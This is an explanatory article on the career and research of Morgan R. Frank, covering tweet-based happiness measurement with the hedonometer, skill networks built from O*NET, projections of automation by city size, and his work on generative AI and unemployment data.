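# Morgan R. Frank: career and research, from Vermont's Computational Story Lab to Pittsburgh and after

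## Morgan Frank's career and the terms his research uses

Morgan R. Frank is a computational social scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect jobs, skills and higher education. He is an associate professor in the Department of Design and Innovation at Case Western Reserve University's Weatherhead School of Management in Cleveland, Ohio. His best-known recent work compares theories about which jobs AI threatens with records of who claimed unemployment benefits. Frank could find no dataset that broke those claims down by occupation, so his team phoned state unemployment offices and persuaded them to release the figures, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service.

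Frank came to the study of automation and work from mathematics. Frank (2026) lists thirty published papers in his curriculum vitae. The earliest are about number grids, social networks and the happiness expressed in tweets, and the first on automation and work date from 2018.

### University of Vermont, 2008–2014

Frank earned his bachelor's degree in mathematics at the University of Vermont in 2012, with minors in computer science and statistics. That year, he and his adviser, the mathematician Jeff Dinitz, published a paper on counting a special type of Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column.

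He stayed at Vermont to earn a master's degree in applied mathematics and a graduate certificate in complex systems, both in 2014. During those two years he was a research assistant in the Computational Story Lab, a group of applied mathematicians who work on large-scale problems in fields as different as sociology and ecology. Peter Sheridan Dodds and Chris Danforth direct the lab. Danforth's *Curriculum Vitae* lists Frank among the master's students they advised together.

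The lab is home to the hedonometer, an instrument that scores the average happiness of the words in a large text, and in 2013 Frank co-wrote two papers that used tweets from different places to study happiness. The University of Vermont's *Research Group* listing gives the title of his thesis as *Standing swells surveyed showing surprisingly stable solutions for the Lorenz '96 system*. The Lorenz '96 system is a toy model of the atmosphere, made up of a ring of numbers that each change under the influence of their neighbors. The ring behaves chaotically for many settings, but Frank's thesis dealt with wave patterns that hold steady.

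Frank has continued to work with researchers at the University of Vermont. He was a scientist in residence in its mathematics department in the summer of 2021, and he wrote papers with Dodds and Danforth on methods for comparing texts in 2021 and 2023. With them and others he also wrote *The Resume Paradox*, a preprint that applies the Vermont text-analysis methods to his later subject, in a study of résumés and pay gaps.

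### MIT, 2014–2020

After a summer as a data science intern at LinkedIn, Frank began a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab, which combines technology with design and social research. His adviser was Iyad Rahwan, who led the Scalable Cooperation group. The Media Lab lists Frank among the group's people, and he describes his role there in *Research Agenda* as graduate research assistant. He received his PhD in 2019.

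The group studied how technology changes the ways people cooperate, and Frank's work there included research on online surveys as well as jobs. The survey project appears as Honest Crowds on the MIT Media Lab's *Scalable Cooperation* page. Survey platforms often pay a flat rate for each completed questionnaire, so participants earn most by rushing. Frank, Rahwan and others looked for payment schemes that would reward honest and informative answers, and in 2017 they published a large online test of one scheme, Bayesian truth serum.

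Frank's research soon focused mainly on labor. *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, which he wrote with Rahwan and three others, appeared in February 2018, although Pittwire dates his first publication on AI and labor to 2019. The 2019 paper, *Toward understanding the impact of artificial intelligence on labor*, has twelve co-authors, including the economists David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson and David Deming. Between the two papers, Frank spent a year as a visiting scholar at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management.

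*The complexity of the future of work*, Frank's doctoral dissertation, starts from the observation that a new technology changes the demand for a narrow set of skills, while most studies of employment sort work into very broad classes, such as cognitive and physical or routine and non-routine. A tool that drafts contracts, for example, affects a few of the things that lawyers and paralegals do, rather than cognitive work in general. Frank instead began with individual skills, mapped which ones tend to go together, and then examined whether that map helps to predict how workers move between occupations and cities. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Morgan Frank Dissertation Defense* notice, his committee consisted of Rahwan; Brynjolfsson, who was then at MIT's management school; and Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a Media Lab professor.

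Pentland then supervised Frank's year as a postdoctoral associate at MIT's Sociotechnical Systems Research Center, from June 2019 to 2020. Frank was also affiliated with the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society and the Initiative on the Digital Economy. During that year, Frank studied how the future of work was taking shape in American cities.

### Pittsburgh and Case Western Reserve, from 2020

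In 2020 Frank became an assistant professor in the Department of Informatics and Networked Systems at the University of Pittsburgh's School of Computing and Information. Explaining his choice in an interview for the university's *Meet SCI's New Faculty* series, he called the school "a melting pot for thinkers with a diverse range of backgrounds." He said that social scientists from elsewhere in the university came to it for help with data-heavy projects, and that its own researchers worked on other departments' questions. He also said his research combined complex systems and data science "to test the boundaries of labor economics" and to understand how technological change affects society.

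The same profile describes his approach with two terms from biology. Many studies look at "phenotypic" labor trends, the visible traits of an economy, such as total employment or average wages. Frank's research looks at "genotypic" processes at the level of skills, which underlie those traits as genes underlie the traits of a body. The analogy is loose, but it summarizes the dissertation's argument and explains why he later put so much effort into finding data more detailed than the official statistics.

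Frank says he moved to Case Western Reserve University in 2025, but the university's *Morgan R. Frank* page gives the year as 2026. Pittwire still described him as an assistant professor at Pittsburgh in April 2026.

Frank is also a Digital Fellow of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and a fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, and he remains a research affiliate of the Media Lab and a fellow of MIT Connection Science. Frank and Case Western Reserve call the Microsoft position Advising Fellow, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Morgan R. Frank* page lists it as Senior Fellow.

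### Grants

Frank's unemployment project began in February 2021 with $16,000 from an internal University of Pittsburgh fund for a study of detailed unemployment and the resilience of urban workers. Larger grants for related research followed in 2022. The Russell Sage Foundation gave $35,000 for research on college education and skills, to which the university added $25,000, and the Heinz Foundation gave $194,614 for a study of how workers in fossil fuel extraction could move into green industry. In 2024, Walmart gave $250,000 to a project on which Frank was a co-investigator.

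In 2025, Microsoft's new AI Economy Institute awarded Frank an $80,000 fellowship. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *SCI Researcher's Innovative Work Supported by Microsoft AI Economy Institute* (2025), it supports research that links millions of American résumés to university curricula to study how exposure to AI and the content of a degree affect what happens to graduates. Frank thought the proposal stood out because it combined datasets that other researchers don't have. Some of the data comes from millions of LinkedIn profiles, which his team accessed through a collaboration with Microsoft's AI for Good initiative. Microsoft sells AI products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

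The largest award that year came from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and Frank is one of several investigators on it. The foundation's entry for the grant, *To develop evidence-based foundations for understanding the impact of Artificial Intelligence adoption* (2025), records $1,635,867 to Carnegie Mellon University, under Christophe Combemale; Frank's curriculum vitae gives $1.75 million. Carnegie Mellon and MIT lead the project, which the Network Science Institute's announcement, *Northeastern University Joins Major Research Initiative on AI's Impact on the Workforce* (2025), describes as a two-year effort.

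The money covers four lines of research. One team studies how firms adopt AI and how that changes job roles. Another, at the University of California, Los Angeles, follows workers through twenty years of state unemployment insurance data, and a third tests whether records from employers can improve estimates of AI's effects. Frank leads the remaining team, which includes researchers from Northeastern University and the University of Virginia and will build an Observatory for U.S. Job Disruption. In Pittwire's *Pitt joined a multi-institutional team researching the impact of AI on labor* (2025), he explained that the observatory is needed because federal agencies publish total unemployment for states and smaller regions, and it is hard to tell from those totals which occupations or industries the unemployed came from. State unemployment insurance programs ask claimants about their last job.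 The observatory will combine the programs' counts with employment statistics to calculate unemployment risk, Frank's estimate of the probability that a worker in a given occupation, state and month claims benefits. According to the Sloan Foundation's description, the observatory will also provide figures by county, in real time.

### Terms

Complex systems research examines how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts, such as people, words or jobs. Even when each part follows simple rules, the whole can behave in ways that nobody would guess from one part alone. A labor market is an example. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it look for other work that uses their remaining skills. Whether they find any depends on which occupations share those skills, which of those are hiring nearby, and how many other people are looking. Two cities can therefore lose the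 same number of jobs and recover very differently.

Computational social science is the study of social questions with large digital datasets and computational models. Much of the data is a by-product of things people did for their own reasons, such as posting a message, updating a résumé or claiming a benefit. Researchers get far more cases this way than they could from a survey, and they can often follow changes month by month. But they don't choose who is in the data or what the form asked. A study of tweets misses people who never post on Twitter, and a count of benefit claims misses workers who lose a job but never file.

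O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation requires. Researchers use it to turn a job title into a list of measurable traits, then estimate how similar two occupations are or how much of a job a machine might do. It describes occupations, not individual people, so a study that relies on O*NET alone cannot distinguish between two accountants who spend their days differently.

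An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, not whether jobs will be lost. If AI can draft most of what a technical writer produces, the occupation gets a high score whether employers then dismiss writers, ask the same writers for more documents, or hire more writers because documentation has become cheaper. Researchers also base their scores on different ideas of what makes a job vulnerable, and Frank's team found that the scores often conflict. Frank has since written *Making AI Exposure Meaningful: Understanding Potential, Not Prediction* with Daniel Rock and two others. *Science* was evaluating the paper in July 2026.

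A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from text and can write, code and answer questions. The models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, are familiar examples. Frank was publishing on automation well before that release, so his early papers are about older kinds of AI and machines. In 2023 he titled a brief for Canada's House of Commons *Generative Artificial Intelligence Shatters Models of AI and Labor*.

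Variance explained, or R-squared, is the share of the differences in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for, from 0 to 100%. The usual formula is

R² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors of the model) ÷ (sum of the squared distances from the average).

If 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% of workers in five occupations claim benefits, the average is 3%, and the squared distances from it add up to 10 (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4). A model that predicts 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3% is exactly right about the middle three occupations and two points off for the safest and the riskiest, so its squared errors add up to 8. R-squared is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. Large errors lower it sharply because the formula squares them. Pittwire reported a figure of this type when it said that an ensemble, a model that combines several exposure scores into one, could predict "close to 20%" of changes in employment. That leaves most of the differences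 to other causes. Even a higher figure would not prove that AI was responsible, because a score can correlate with job losses that have some other cause.

Frank's research draws on three kinds of evidence, which he took up roughly in sequence. At Vermont he worked with large collections of text, mostly tweets. At MIT he turned to data on the skills that occupations require, and at Pittsburgh he added records of what happened to workers: their unemployment claims, their résumés and the jobs they moved to.

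## Measuring happiness from tweets at the University of Vermont

The Computational Story Lab began measuring the happiness of tweets in 2008, four years before Frank became a research assistant there. Surveys of well-being are slow and expensive, while tweets arrive all day. In *5 Q's for Chris Danforth, Co-Director of the Computational Story Lab*, Danforth told Joshua New that the lab received about 50 million tweets a day and turned them into something like an "emotional weather report." The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported that the lab had a deal with Twitter to receive a random 10% of all tweets.

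### How the hedonometer works

The economist Francis Edgeworth coined the word "hedonometer" in the late 1800s for an imaginary machine that would continuously record how much pleasure a person felt. The lab's hedonometer measures happiness from words alone. Dodds, Danforth and three colleagues described it in *Temporal Patterns of Happiness and Information in a Global Social Network* (2011). Frank did not co-write the paper, but the instrument's website, Hedonometer, credits more than fifty members of the lab, including him.

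The team took the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources: Google Books, the *New York Times*, song lyrics and Twitter. Many words appeared in more than one source, so the merged list had 10,222 words. The team paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. Fifty people rated each word, and its score is the average of their ratings. "Laughter" has the highest score, 8.50, and "terrorist" the lowest, 1.30.

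To score a text, the hedonometer counts how often each word on the list occurs, drops the words that score between 4 and 6, and averages the rest:

h(T) = (sum of h(w) × f(w) over all remaining words) ÷ (sum of f(w) over the same words)

Here T is the text, h(w) is the score of the word w, and f(w) is the number of times it occurs. "Rainbow" scores 8.1 and "earthquake" 1.9, so a text with three uses of "rainbow" and one of "earthquake" gets (3 × 8.1 + 1.9) ÷ 4, or 6.55. If the text also had ten uses of "the" (4.98) and the hedonometer counted them, the average would fall to about 5.4. Words like "the" are so common that they would pull almost every text toward 5 and hide the differences between texts.

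The formula ignores context. "Not" scores 3.86 and "happy" 8.30, so "not happy" comes out at 6.08, on the happy side of neutral. Dodds and Danforth's team accepts such mistakes because it scores very large texts. The usual analogy is with temperature, where a few particles are a poor guide to how warm a room is but the average over many is stable. According to *A Comparison of Lexicon-Based and ML-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2023), word lists are unreliable for short texts but may work on large ones if the errors are independent.

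Because the score is a simple average, researchers can also calculate how much each word contributes to the difference between two texts' scores. The lab plots these contributions as "word shift graphs," which often explain surprising results. For example, the day of Osama bin Laden's death has a low score, although many people expect a high one. The word "celebration" appeared in the tweets, but most of the language was about a hated man and a violent death.

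### Happiness and distance

Frank was the first author of a study of how people's words change as they move around. Earlier researchers had tracked movement with mobile phone records, which show the nearest antenna tower but not what anyone said. *Happiness and the Patterns of Life* (Frank, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) used tweets to study both movement and words. About 1% of the tweets in the lab's 2011 feed carried GPS coordinates, accurate to roughly 10 meters. That gave the team 37 million tweets from about 180,000 people, mostly in the United States. Dodds and Danforth designed the study, Frank prepared the figures and wrote the paper with Danforth, and all four authors analyzed the data.

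For each person, the team averaged the coordinates of all their tweets to get an "expected location." Someone who tweets equally often from home and from an office 10 km away has an expected location halfway between, perhaps in a place where they have never stopped. The team also calculated each person's radius of gyration, or "gyradius," which measures how widely their tweets spread around that point:

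gyradius = √(average squared distance of the person's tweets from their expected location)

The commuter in the example is always 5 km from the expected location when tweeting, so the gyradius is 5 km.

The team then sorted the tweets by distance into ten equal groups of more than 500,000 and scored each group as a single text. Tweets from about 1 km away, the distance of a short commute, had the lowest score, 5.96. Tweets from less than 1 km away were slightly happier. Beyond 1 km, happiness rose with the logarithm of distance, reaching 6.13 at about 2,500 km. Each tenfold increase in distance, such as from 10 km to 100 km, added about 0.05 points.

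The total rise was 0.17 on a scale from 1 to 9, on which texts usually score between 5 and 7, according to the lab's guide on Hedonometer. In *Gauging the happiness benefit of US urban parks through Twitter*, a later study with the same instrument, tweets from parks scored 5.96 and comparison tweets 5.86. Frank and his co-authors call their own difference a small signal that the hedonometer can still detect.

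People far from their expected location wrote "beach," "restaurant" and "dinner" more often, and "no," "don't," "hate" and "damn" less often. The drop in negative words contributed most to the difference. However, the happy words "lol," "love" and "me" were more common close to the expected location.

The study can't show that travel makes people happier. When the team grouped people by gyradius instead of grouping tweets by distance, the result was almost the same: people who range widely use happier words. Tweets from 2,500 km away can only come from people who travel that far, and Frank and colleagues expect those people to be better off than average. The far and near groups therefore contain different mixes of people, and the comparison doesn't track how any one person's words change with distance. The pattern also held in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Chicago but not in New York, the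 fourth city they checked.

### Happiness by state and city

The lab's other study that year, *The Geography of Happiness* (Mitchell, Frank and colleagues, 2013), compared places. Frank was the second of five authors, after Lewis Mitchell. They scored over 10 million tweets sent from 373 urban areas in 2011, and ranked the states as well. They left out state names because some are happier words than others.

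Hawaii was the happiest state at 6.16 and Louisiana the saddest at 5.88, against a national average of 6.01. Among cities, Napa, California, came first with 6.26 and Beaumont, Texas, last with 5.83. Tweets from Hawaii, many of them probably by visitors, used the word "beach" and food words a lot. Louisiana's score was low largely because people there swore more.

The team checked the city scores against the polling company Gallup's well-being index, which combines survey questions on subjects such as emotional health, physical health and access to basic necessities. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.328, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a city's place in one ranking is a poor guide to its place in the other.

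The state scores conflicted with a ranking by Oswald and Wu, which used survey answers about life satisfaction and put Louisiana first. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that those answers dated from 2005 to 2008, and that their own scores correlated strongly with four other measures: Gallup's index, a health ranking, an index of peacefulness and the rate of shootings. But three of those four measure health or violence rather than how people feel, so they are good evidence that tweets reflect living conditions but don't settle whether people in Louisiana are satisfied with their lives. Someone can be content in a state with a lot of crime, and can swear while in a good mood.

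Word happiness was also higher in richer cities and lower in cities with more obesity, with a correlation of −0.339 across 190 metropolitan areas. Because the cities also differ in education, age and ways of speaking, we can't tell from these comparisons whether any one factor causes the happiness. The tweets also don't represent all residents. About 15% of online adults used Twitter regularly at the time, young adults and minorities were overrepresented, and only a small fraction of tweets carried a location. Mexican cities near the border looked very sad because the hedonometer's word list scored the Spanish words "con" (with) and "sin" (without) as negative English words.

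Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, comparing over a billion tweets with 1.73 million Gallup survey responses from 1,208 US counties. Counties whose tweets scored as happier on the Vermont word list reported *lower* life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.27. Reweighting both samples to match the population's age, gender, income and education hardly changed the results, so the unusual makeup of Twitter's users wasn't the main explanation.

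The common words "lol," "love" and "good," along with pronouns such as "you," "my" and "me," supplied roughly 20% of the positive score, and people used them more in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. Removing 15 words from the list changed the correlation between its scores and reported happiness from −0.07 to 0.16. There was a hint of this in the 2013 data, where "love," "me" and "my" were more common in cities with fewer college graduates.

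The temperature analogy fails here because errors cancel out over millions of tweets only if they are unconnected, and these errors follow region and class. If people in one area use "lol" in ways that have little to do with happiness, collecting more of their tweets repeats the mistake. Jaidka and colleagues did better with models that used survey answers to learn which words go with well-being, including words that don't sound emotional. Their best models reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, although they had the advantage of training on the same kind of county data.

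The county study covered different places and more years than the 2013 one, and life satisfaction is narrower than Gallup's combined index. Still, the county study makes the city correlation of 0.328 weak support for using the original list to rank places by their residents' happiness. The distance result is less exposed to this problem. "Lol," "love" and "me" were more common close to people's expected locations, so removing them would probably widen the gap between near and far. The differences in wealth between people who travel and people who don't would remain.

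### Positive words in ten languages

The average American tweet text scores about 6 on the hedonometer's scale, where 5 is neutral, partly because common English words lean positive. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2014) tested whether other languages lean the same way. Frank was the fourth of its fourteen authors, and *PNAS* published it in 2015.

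The team gathered 24 collections of text in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian, from books, news, social media, subtitles and lyrics. Native speakers gave about five million ratings in total, covering roughly 10,000 words per language. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above the neutral score of 5. Rare words were almost as positive as common ones; the average score fell by only about 0.1 points for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking. This positive tilt in vocabulary doesn't mean that speakers are happy or that every text is positive. The team's scores for *Moby Dick*, for example, drop below neutral in places.

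David Garcia, Antonios Garas and Frank Schweitzer disagreed in a letter to the journal. They had already found, in *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (2012), that people use positive words more often, which conflicts with the claim that frequency hardly matters. They also suspected that the cartoon faces on the rating scale had nudged people toward happier answers.

The fourteen authors answered both points in *Reply to Garcia et al* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2015). They compared their scores with those from another large survey and found that the medians for the words rated in both differed by only 0.07, much less than the positivity bias itself. An older survey had also used cartoon figures, but its median was lower than the other survey's, whereas the critics' explanation predicted a higher one.

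On word frequency, the reply argued that gaps among the rarer words in the critics' list distorted their analysis. For English books, the critics' approach gives a correlation of 0.105 between a word's happiness and the logarithm of its frequency. The reply's approach gives −0.042 between happiness and frequency rank, where a higher number means a rarer word. Common words are slightly more positive in both analyses, so the disagreement is about how much. This matters little to the hedonometer, which uses each word's own score whatever the overall trend. According to the shorter version in the journal, *Reply to Garcia et al*, all fourteen authors analyzed data, and Dodds and Danforth wrote the text.

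### After Frank left the lab

The lab kept the hedonometer running after Frank moved to MIT in 2014. Firstpost's *Is everybody doing okay* (2020) reported that May 31, 2020, was the saddest day on Twitter in the lab's 13 years of records.

Twitter has since made this kind of research much harder. A blog post, *The Gradual Disappearance of Twitter*, describes a change in the price of the "decahose," the 10% feed the hedonometer relied on. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025), a newer attempt to measure well-being by county, uses a Harvard archive of about 10 billion tweets with locations, which stops on July 12, 2023, when Twitter ended academic access. Anyone updating the 2013 maps would need another source.

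Dodds still teaches the method. His course slides, *Finding Happiness* (2026), include sections on geography and movement. Other researchers have applied the hedonometer to text outside Twitter. *Story and essential meaning dynamics in Bangladesh's July 2024 Student-People's Uprising* (2025) scores public comments on news reports about the protests from July 16 to August 6, 2024. Average happiness fell sharply after the killing of several protesters, and again for several days when the government announced a nationwide curfew.

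## Mapping workplace skills and projecting automation, from MIT onwards

At MIT, Frank began to treat occupations as lists of skills, each with an O*NET score for how much it matters in the job, similar to how the hedonometer treats a text as a list of scored words. Most of the research he based on these scores maps the labor market or projects what automation could do to it. Very little of it examines the effects AI has had on jobs.

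### How the skill network works

In his dissertation, Frank objected to broad classes of work, which can hide large differences between occupations. Civil engineers and doctors fall into the same class because both do well-paid, non-routine cognitive work after a long education, yet most of their skills don't transfer between the two jobs. The research team used this example in *Skillscape*, an MIT Media Lab blog post, to explain why it wanted finer categories.

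*Unpacking the polarization of workplace skills* (2018) builds those categories from individual skills. Frank and Ahmad Alabdulkareem were joint lead authors. In general, Alabdulkareem created the network and Frank did further analyses to validate it, according to a note in Frank's dissertation.

The team used importance scores for 161 skills in 672 occupations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (essential). "Skills" here includes knowledge and abilities, so mathematics and peripheral vision both count. Raw scores would be misleading, because nearly every job involves communicating with supervisors and peers, and that skill would look connected to everything. The team therefore compared each skill's weight in one occupation with its weight in all of them:

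relative use = (skill's share of the occupation's total score) ÷ (skill's share of the total score of all occupations)

If manual dexterity makes up 1% of a dentist's total and 0.5% of the total for all occupations, the result is 2. Any result above 1 means the occupation relies on the skill more than usual.

The next step was to link skills that the same occupations rely on:

link strength = (number of occupations that rely on both skills) ÷ (number that rely on the more widespread of the two)

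Suppose 100 occupations rely on negotiation, 80 on persuasion and 60 on both. The link strength is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6. Dividing by the larger number prevents a rare skill from looking closely tied to a common one just because the few occupations that use it also use the common one. The link strength doesn't explain why two skills go together. One may make the other more productive, or people may find it easy to learn both together.

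Finally, the team ran an algorithm that looks for groups of skills with dense links within each group and sparse links between groups. The team did not set the number of groups in advance, and the algorithm found two. One contains social and cognitive skills, such as negotiation, mathematics and complex problem solving, and the other contains sensory and physical skills, such as manual dexterity and low-light vision.

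The split depends partly on how O*NET describes work. *Inferring Networks of Interdependent Labor Skills to Illuminate Urban Economic Structure* instead links skills that tend to occur in the same metropolitan areas. Its network had the same two lobes when built from O*NET's general entries, but little overall structure when built from O*NET's longer list of work activities.

### Wages and job changes

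To connect the network to pay, the team calculated each occupation's cognitive share, which is the total score of its social and cognitive skills divided by the total score of all its skills. Across all occupations, the correlation between cognitive share and annual wage was 0.42. Frank's slides, *Unpacking complexity in workplace skills* (2018), illustrated the pattern with dishwashers, who earned about $18,000 a year, taxi drivers ($23,000), chiropractors ($80,000) and chief executives ($166,000).

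On its own, the cognitive share explains 15% of the differences in wages, while education and the routineness of the work explain 12% each. The sum of an occupation's importance scores, which reflects how much skill of any kind it demands, explains 30%. A model with all four explains 49%, or 42% without the cognitive share. The divide between the clusters therefore adds something to the older explanations, although pay follows the total amount of skill more closely than the type.

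The team also tested whether the network could predict how people change jobs. They used data on 5,400 people from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, who reported one occupation in 2014 and a different one a year later. The more strongly a skill was linked to the skills that a worker's old job relied on, the more likely the new job was to rely on it. The strength of these links also helped to predict which skills occupations and cities would come to rely on.

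The team inferred workers' skills from the O*NET profiles of their occupations instead of testing the workers. A worker who "acquired" a skill is therefore someone whose new job title has that skill in its profile.

People who left the most physical jobs tended to move to slightly more cognitive ones, but the change was smaller than if they had picked their next job at random. The same was true in reverse for people who left the most cognitive jobs. Better-paid occupations rely more on social and cognitive skills, so a physical worker who changes jobs is more likely to move to a job with similar pay than to a better-paid one.

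The evidence about workers between the two clusters is less clear. The MIT Media Lab post describes them as stuck, based on national employment figures that bunch at three points along the cognitive scale. Those figures show how many people hold such jobs at one time, but not whether the same people stay in them. In the survey, people who started near the middle made bigger moves than random choice would predict, but the survey follows each person for only about a year and a half, which is too short to show a career.

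Later researchers have added a hierarchy to the map. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* reports that some specialized skills build on general ones and others don't, and that workers who lack the general skills often get stuck in specializations that don't build on them. That structure became more pronounced between 2005 and 2019. *Structurally Conditioned Diffusion Reproduces Skills-Based Stratification* (2026) argues that moves up and down the wage ladder meet different resistance even when the skills are equally close. The 2018 network can't represent this difference because each of its links has the same strength in both directions.

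The team put the network online for workers and planners to explore. Alabdulkareem told Nature Middle East that it was useful as a map but "never going to give you the answer."

### Automation in small and large cities

Frank had published a projection of automation in American cities five months before the skill network. Frank, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, calculated an "expected job impact" for each city:

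expected job impact = sum over all occupations of (share of local jobs × estimated probability of automation)

If 60% of a city's workers have jobs with a 0.9 probability of automation and 40% have jobs with a 0.2 probability, the city's expected job impact is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. In a city with those shares reversed, it is 0.48. The difference comes entirely from the mix of jobs, since the probabilities are the same in both cities.

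The team applied the formula to about 700 occupations in 380 urban areas, using employment figures from 2014. Every city scored between about 0.5 and 0.75. The 50 smallest cities had a combined score of 0.65 and the 50 largest 0.60. Each tenfold increase in size lowered the score by about 3.2 percentage points, and size explained 28% of the differences between cities.

Large cities scored lower mainly because they have more managers and technical specialists, whose jobs were rated unlikely to be automated. The number of workers in the most specialized group, which includes mathematicians and chemists, grew as city size to the power of 1.39, so a city twice as large would have about 2.6 times as many. Small cities had relatively more cashiers, whose jobs were rated likely to be automated. Elementary school teachers narrowed the gap, because small cities also employ relatively more of them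 and their work looked hard to automate.

Frank and colleagues attribute the pattern to the division of labor. Large cities have larger firms, which can support specialists and the managers who coordinate them. But specialization alone doesn't protect a city. Detroit specialized in car manufacturing and declined, while the San Francisco Bay Area specialized in information technology and flourished.

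A statistical model using city size, income, education, economic output and the number of different occupations explained 53% of the differences in expected job impact. Adding measures of specialization raised this to 66%. But the team calculated both the impact scores and the specialization measures from the same local employment figures, so the good fit does not show that the model can forecast job losses.

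"Impact" includes changes in what people do at work, so a score of 0.65 does not mean that 65% of workers will lose their jobs. When banks installed cash machines, branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose. The tellers spent more time on customer relationships and investment advice.

### The automation probabilities

The main weakness of the cities study is that its probabilities come from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, whose estimates rest on expert judgment about what machines would be able to do. Frey and Osborne concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerization. A study for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, used a different method and put the figure at 9%.

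Frank and colleagues call the probabilities an "educated guess" and use them only to compare cities. When they repeated the calculation with the OECD study's estimates, small cities still scored higher, but the correlation with city size weakened from −0.53 to −0.26. In another check, the relationship disappeared only when the estimates were wrong by more than 50%.

These checks are reassuring if the errors are scattered among occupations. Errors in the same direction are more serious, as with the hedonometer. If the experts underestimated what machines could do in technical and managerial jobs, which large cities have more of, correcting the mistake would raise large cities' scores most. In the invented example, if the jobs rated 0.2 should have been rated 0.9, both cities would score 0.9 and the gap would disappear.

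Frank again used occupation-level estimates of computerization in *Universal resilience patterns in labor markets*, a 2021 paper he led jointly with Esteban Moro. The paper simulates automation, with Chicago as its worked example, by removing every occupation whose probability of computerization is above a chosen threshold. Everyone in a removed occupation becomes unemployed at once, and nobody else can move into it. As the threshold falls, a city loses both jobs and the connections that would let displaced workers find other ones. The simulation includes the job-to-job moves that the small-cities formula leaves out, but its results still depend on whether the estimates identify the right occupations.

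### What forecasters were missing

In *Toward understanding the impact of artificial intelligence on labor* (2019), Frank, Autor and colleagues turned from making projections to explaining why projections disagreed so much. Pessimists could point to robots that had reduced manufacturing employment, and optimists to technologies that had created new work. Both effects occur, but for different workers, and the available data were too coarse to show which workers would experience which. Frank's dissertation summarizes the argument as three barriers: sparse data on skills, limited models of how labor markets recover, and a habit of studying places in isolation.

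O*NET illustrates how skills data can be too broad and too slow to change. It rates "installation" as equally important for plumbers and computer programmers, who install very different things. It lists "programming" as a single skill, although employers want particular languages and the popular ones change quickly. O*NET has received partial updates twice a year since 2014, far more often than the printed dictionary it replaced, but demand for skills can change faster than its list does.

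The thirteen authors wanted categories that adapt as work changes. They suggested adding job advertisements and online résumés, which show what employers ask for and how people move between jobs, and using recent patents to identify tasks that machines might soon do. Companies own much of the résumé and vacancy data, so the authors proposed a secure system that would let researchers use it without exposing personal information. These sources are also incomplete, since some industries advertise and recruit online much more than others.

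Better data would still leave open the question of what displaced workers can do next. Frank's example is paralegals, who share many skills with human resources specialists. If software took over much of their work, paralegals might realistically move into human resources, partly because it relies on social skills that seemed hard to automate. Frank and his coauthors borrowed an idea from ecology, where the density of connections between species affects how well an ecosystem survives the loss of one. They proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that a city whose occupations share many skills might similarly absorb a shock that would cause lasting unemployment elsewhere.

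National averages also hide differences between places. O*NET describes one typical software developer for the whole country, although a developer in Silicon Valley may need more specialized skills than one in a smaller market. A large city may also rely on graduates from university towns, so a disruption in one place can affect employers in another. The paper called for data on local skills and on how workers move between cities.

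### Generative AI and the older models

Canada's House of Commons invited Frank to contribute to its study of AI and the Canadian workforce in 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Frank (2023) argued in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Shatters Models of AI and Labor* that generative AI had overturned an assumption behind most automation forecasts. Researchers had expected robots to replace people in routine physical work and computers to make people in non-routine cognitive work more productive, so artists, designers and scientists looked safe from automation.

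In 2013, Frey and Osborne thought that highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the following decades. They reasoned that creative work has to be valuable as well as new, and people disagree about what is valuable, so engineers had no clear target to build toward. Ten years later, AI systems were writing essays and computer code and producing images. Frank cited a study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, which found that highly educated, well-paid American workers were the most exposed to large language models.

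That is the type of shared error that would weaken the small-cities projection, although Frank doesn't discuss the earlier paper in his brief. The brief shows that AI can do certain tasks, but it doesn't prove that large cities are more at risk. Frank acknowledged that generative AI, like past technologies, might not cause mass unemployment.

He proposed instead to collect evidence on what happens to workers at each stage. Most often, he argued, people keep their jobs and shift to tasks that complement the technology. Those who can't adapt may quit or be dismissed, and if they don't find another job quickly, they may claim unemployment benefits. Employment and wage figures, which earlier studies used to check their forecasts, can miss all of this. An occupation can grow while more of its workers lose their jobs, for instance if employers hire new people with different skills.

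Official data were limited at every stage. O*NET updated each occupation only about every five years, too slowly to track a new activity such as writing prompts for AI systems. The main federal survey of hires and separations didn't record the occupations of workers who left. Unemployment statistics rarely covered occupations at all, because unemployed people have no current occupation. Frank recommended estimating unemployment risk from insurance records instead, which became the idea behind his later observatory.

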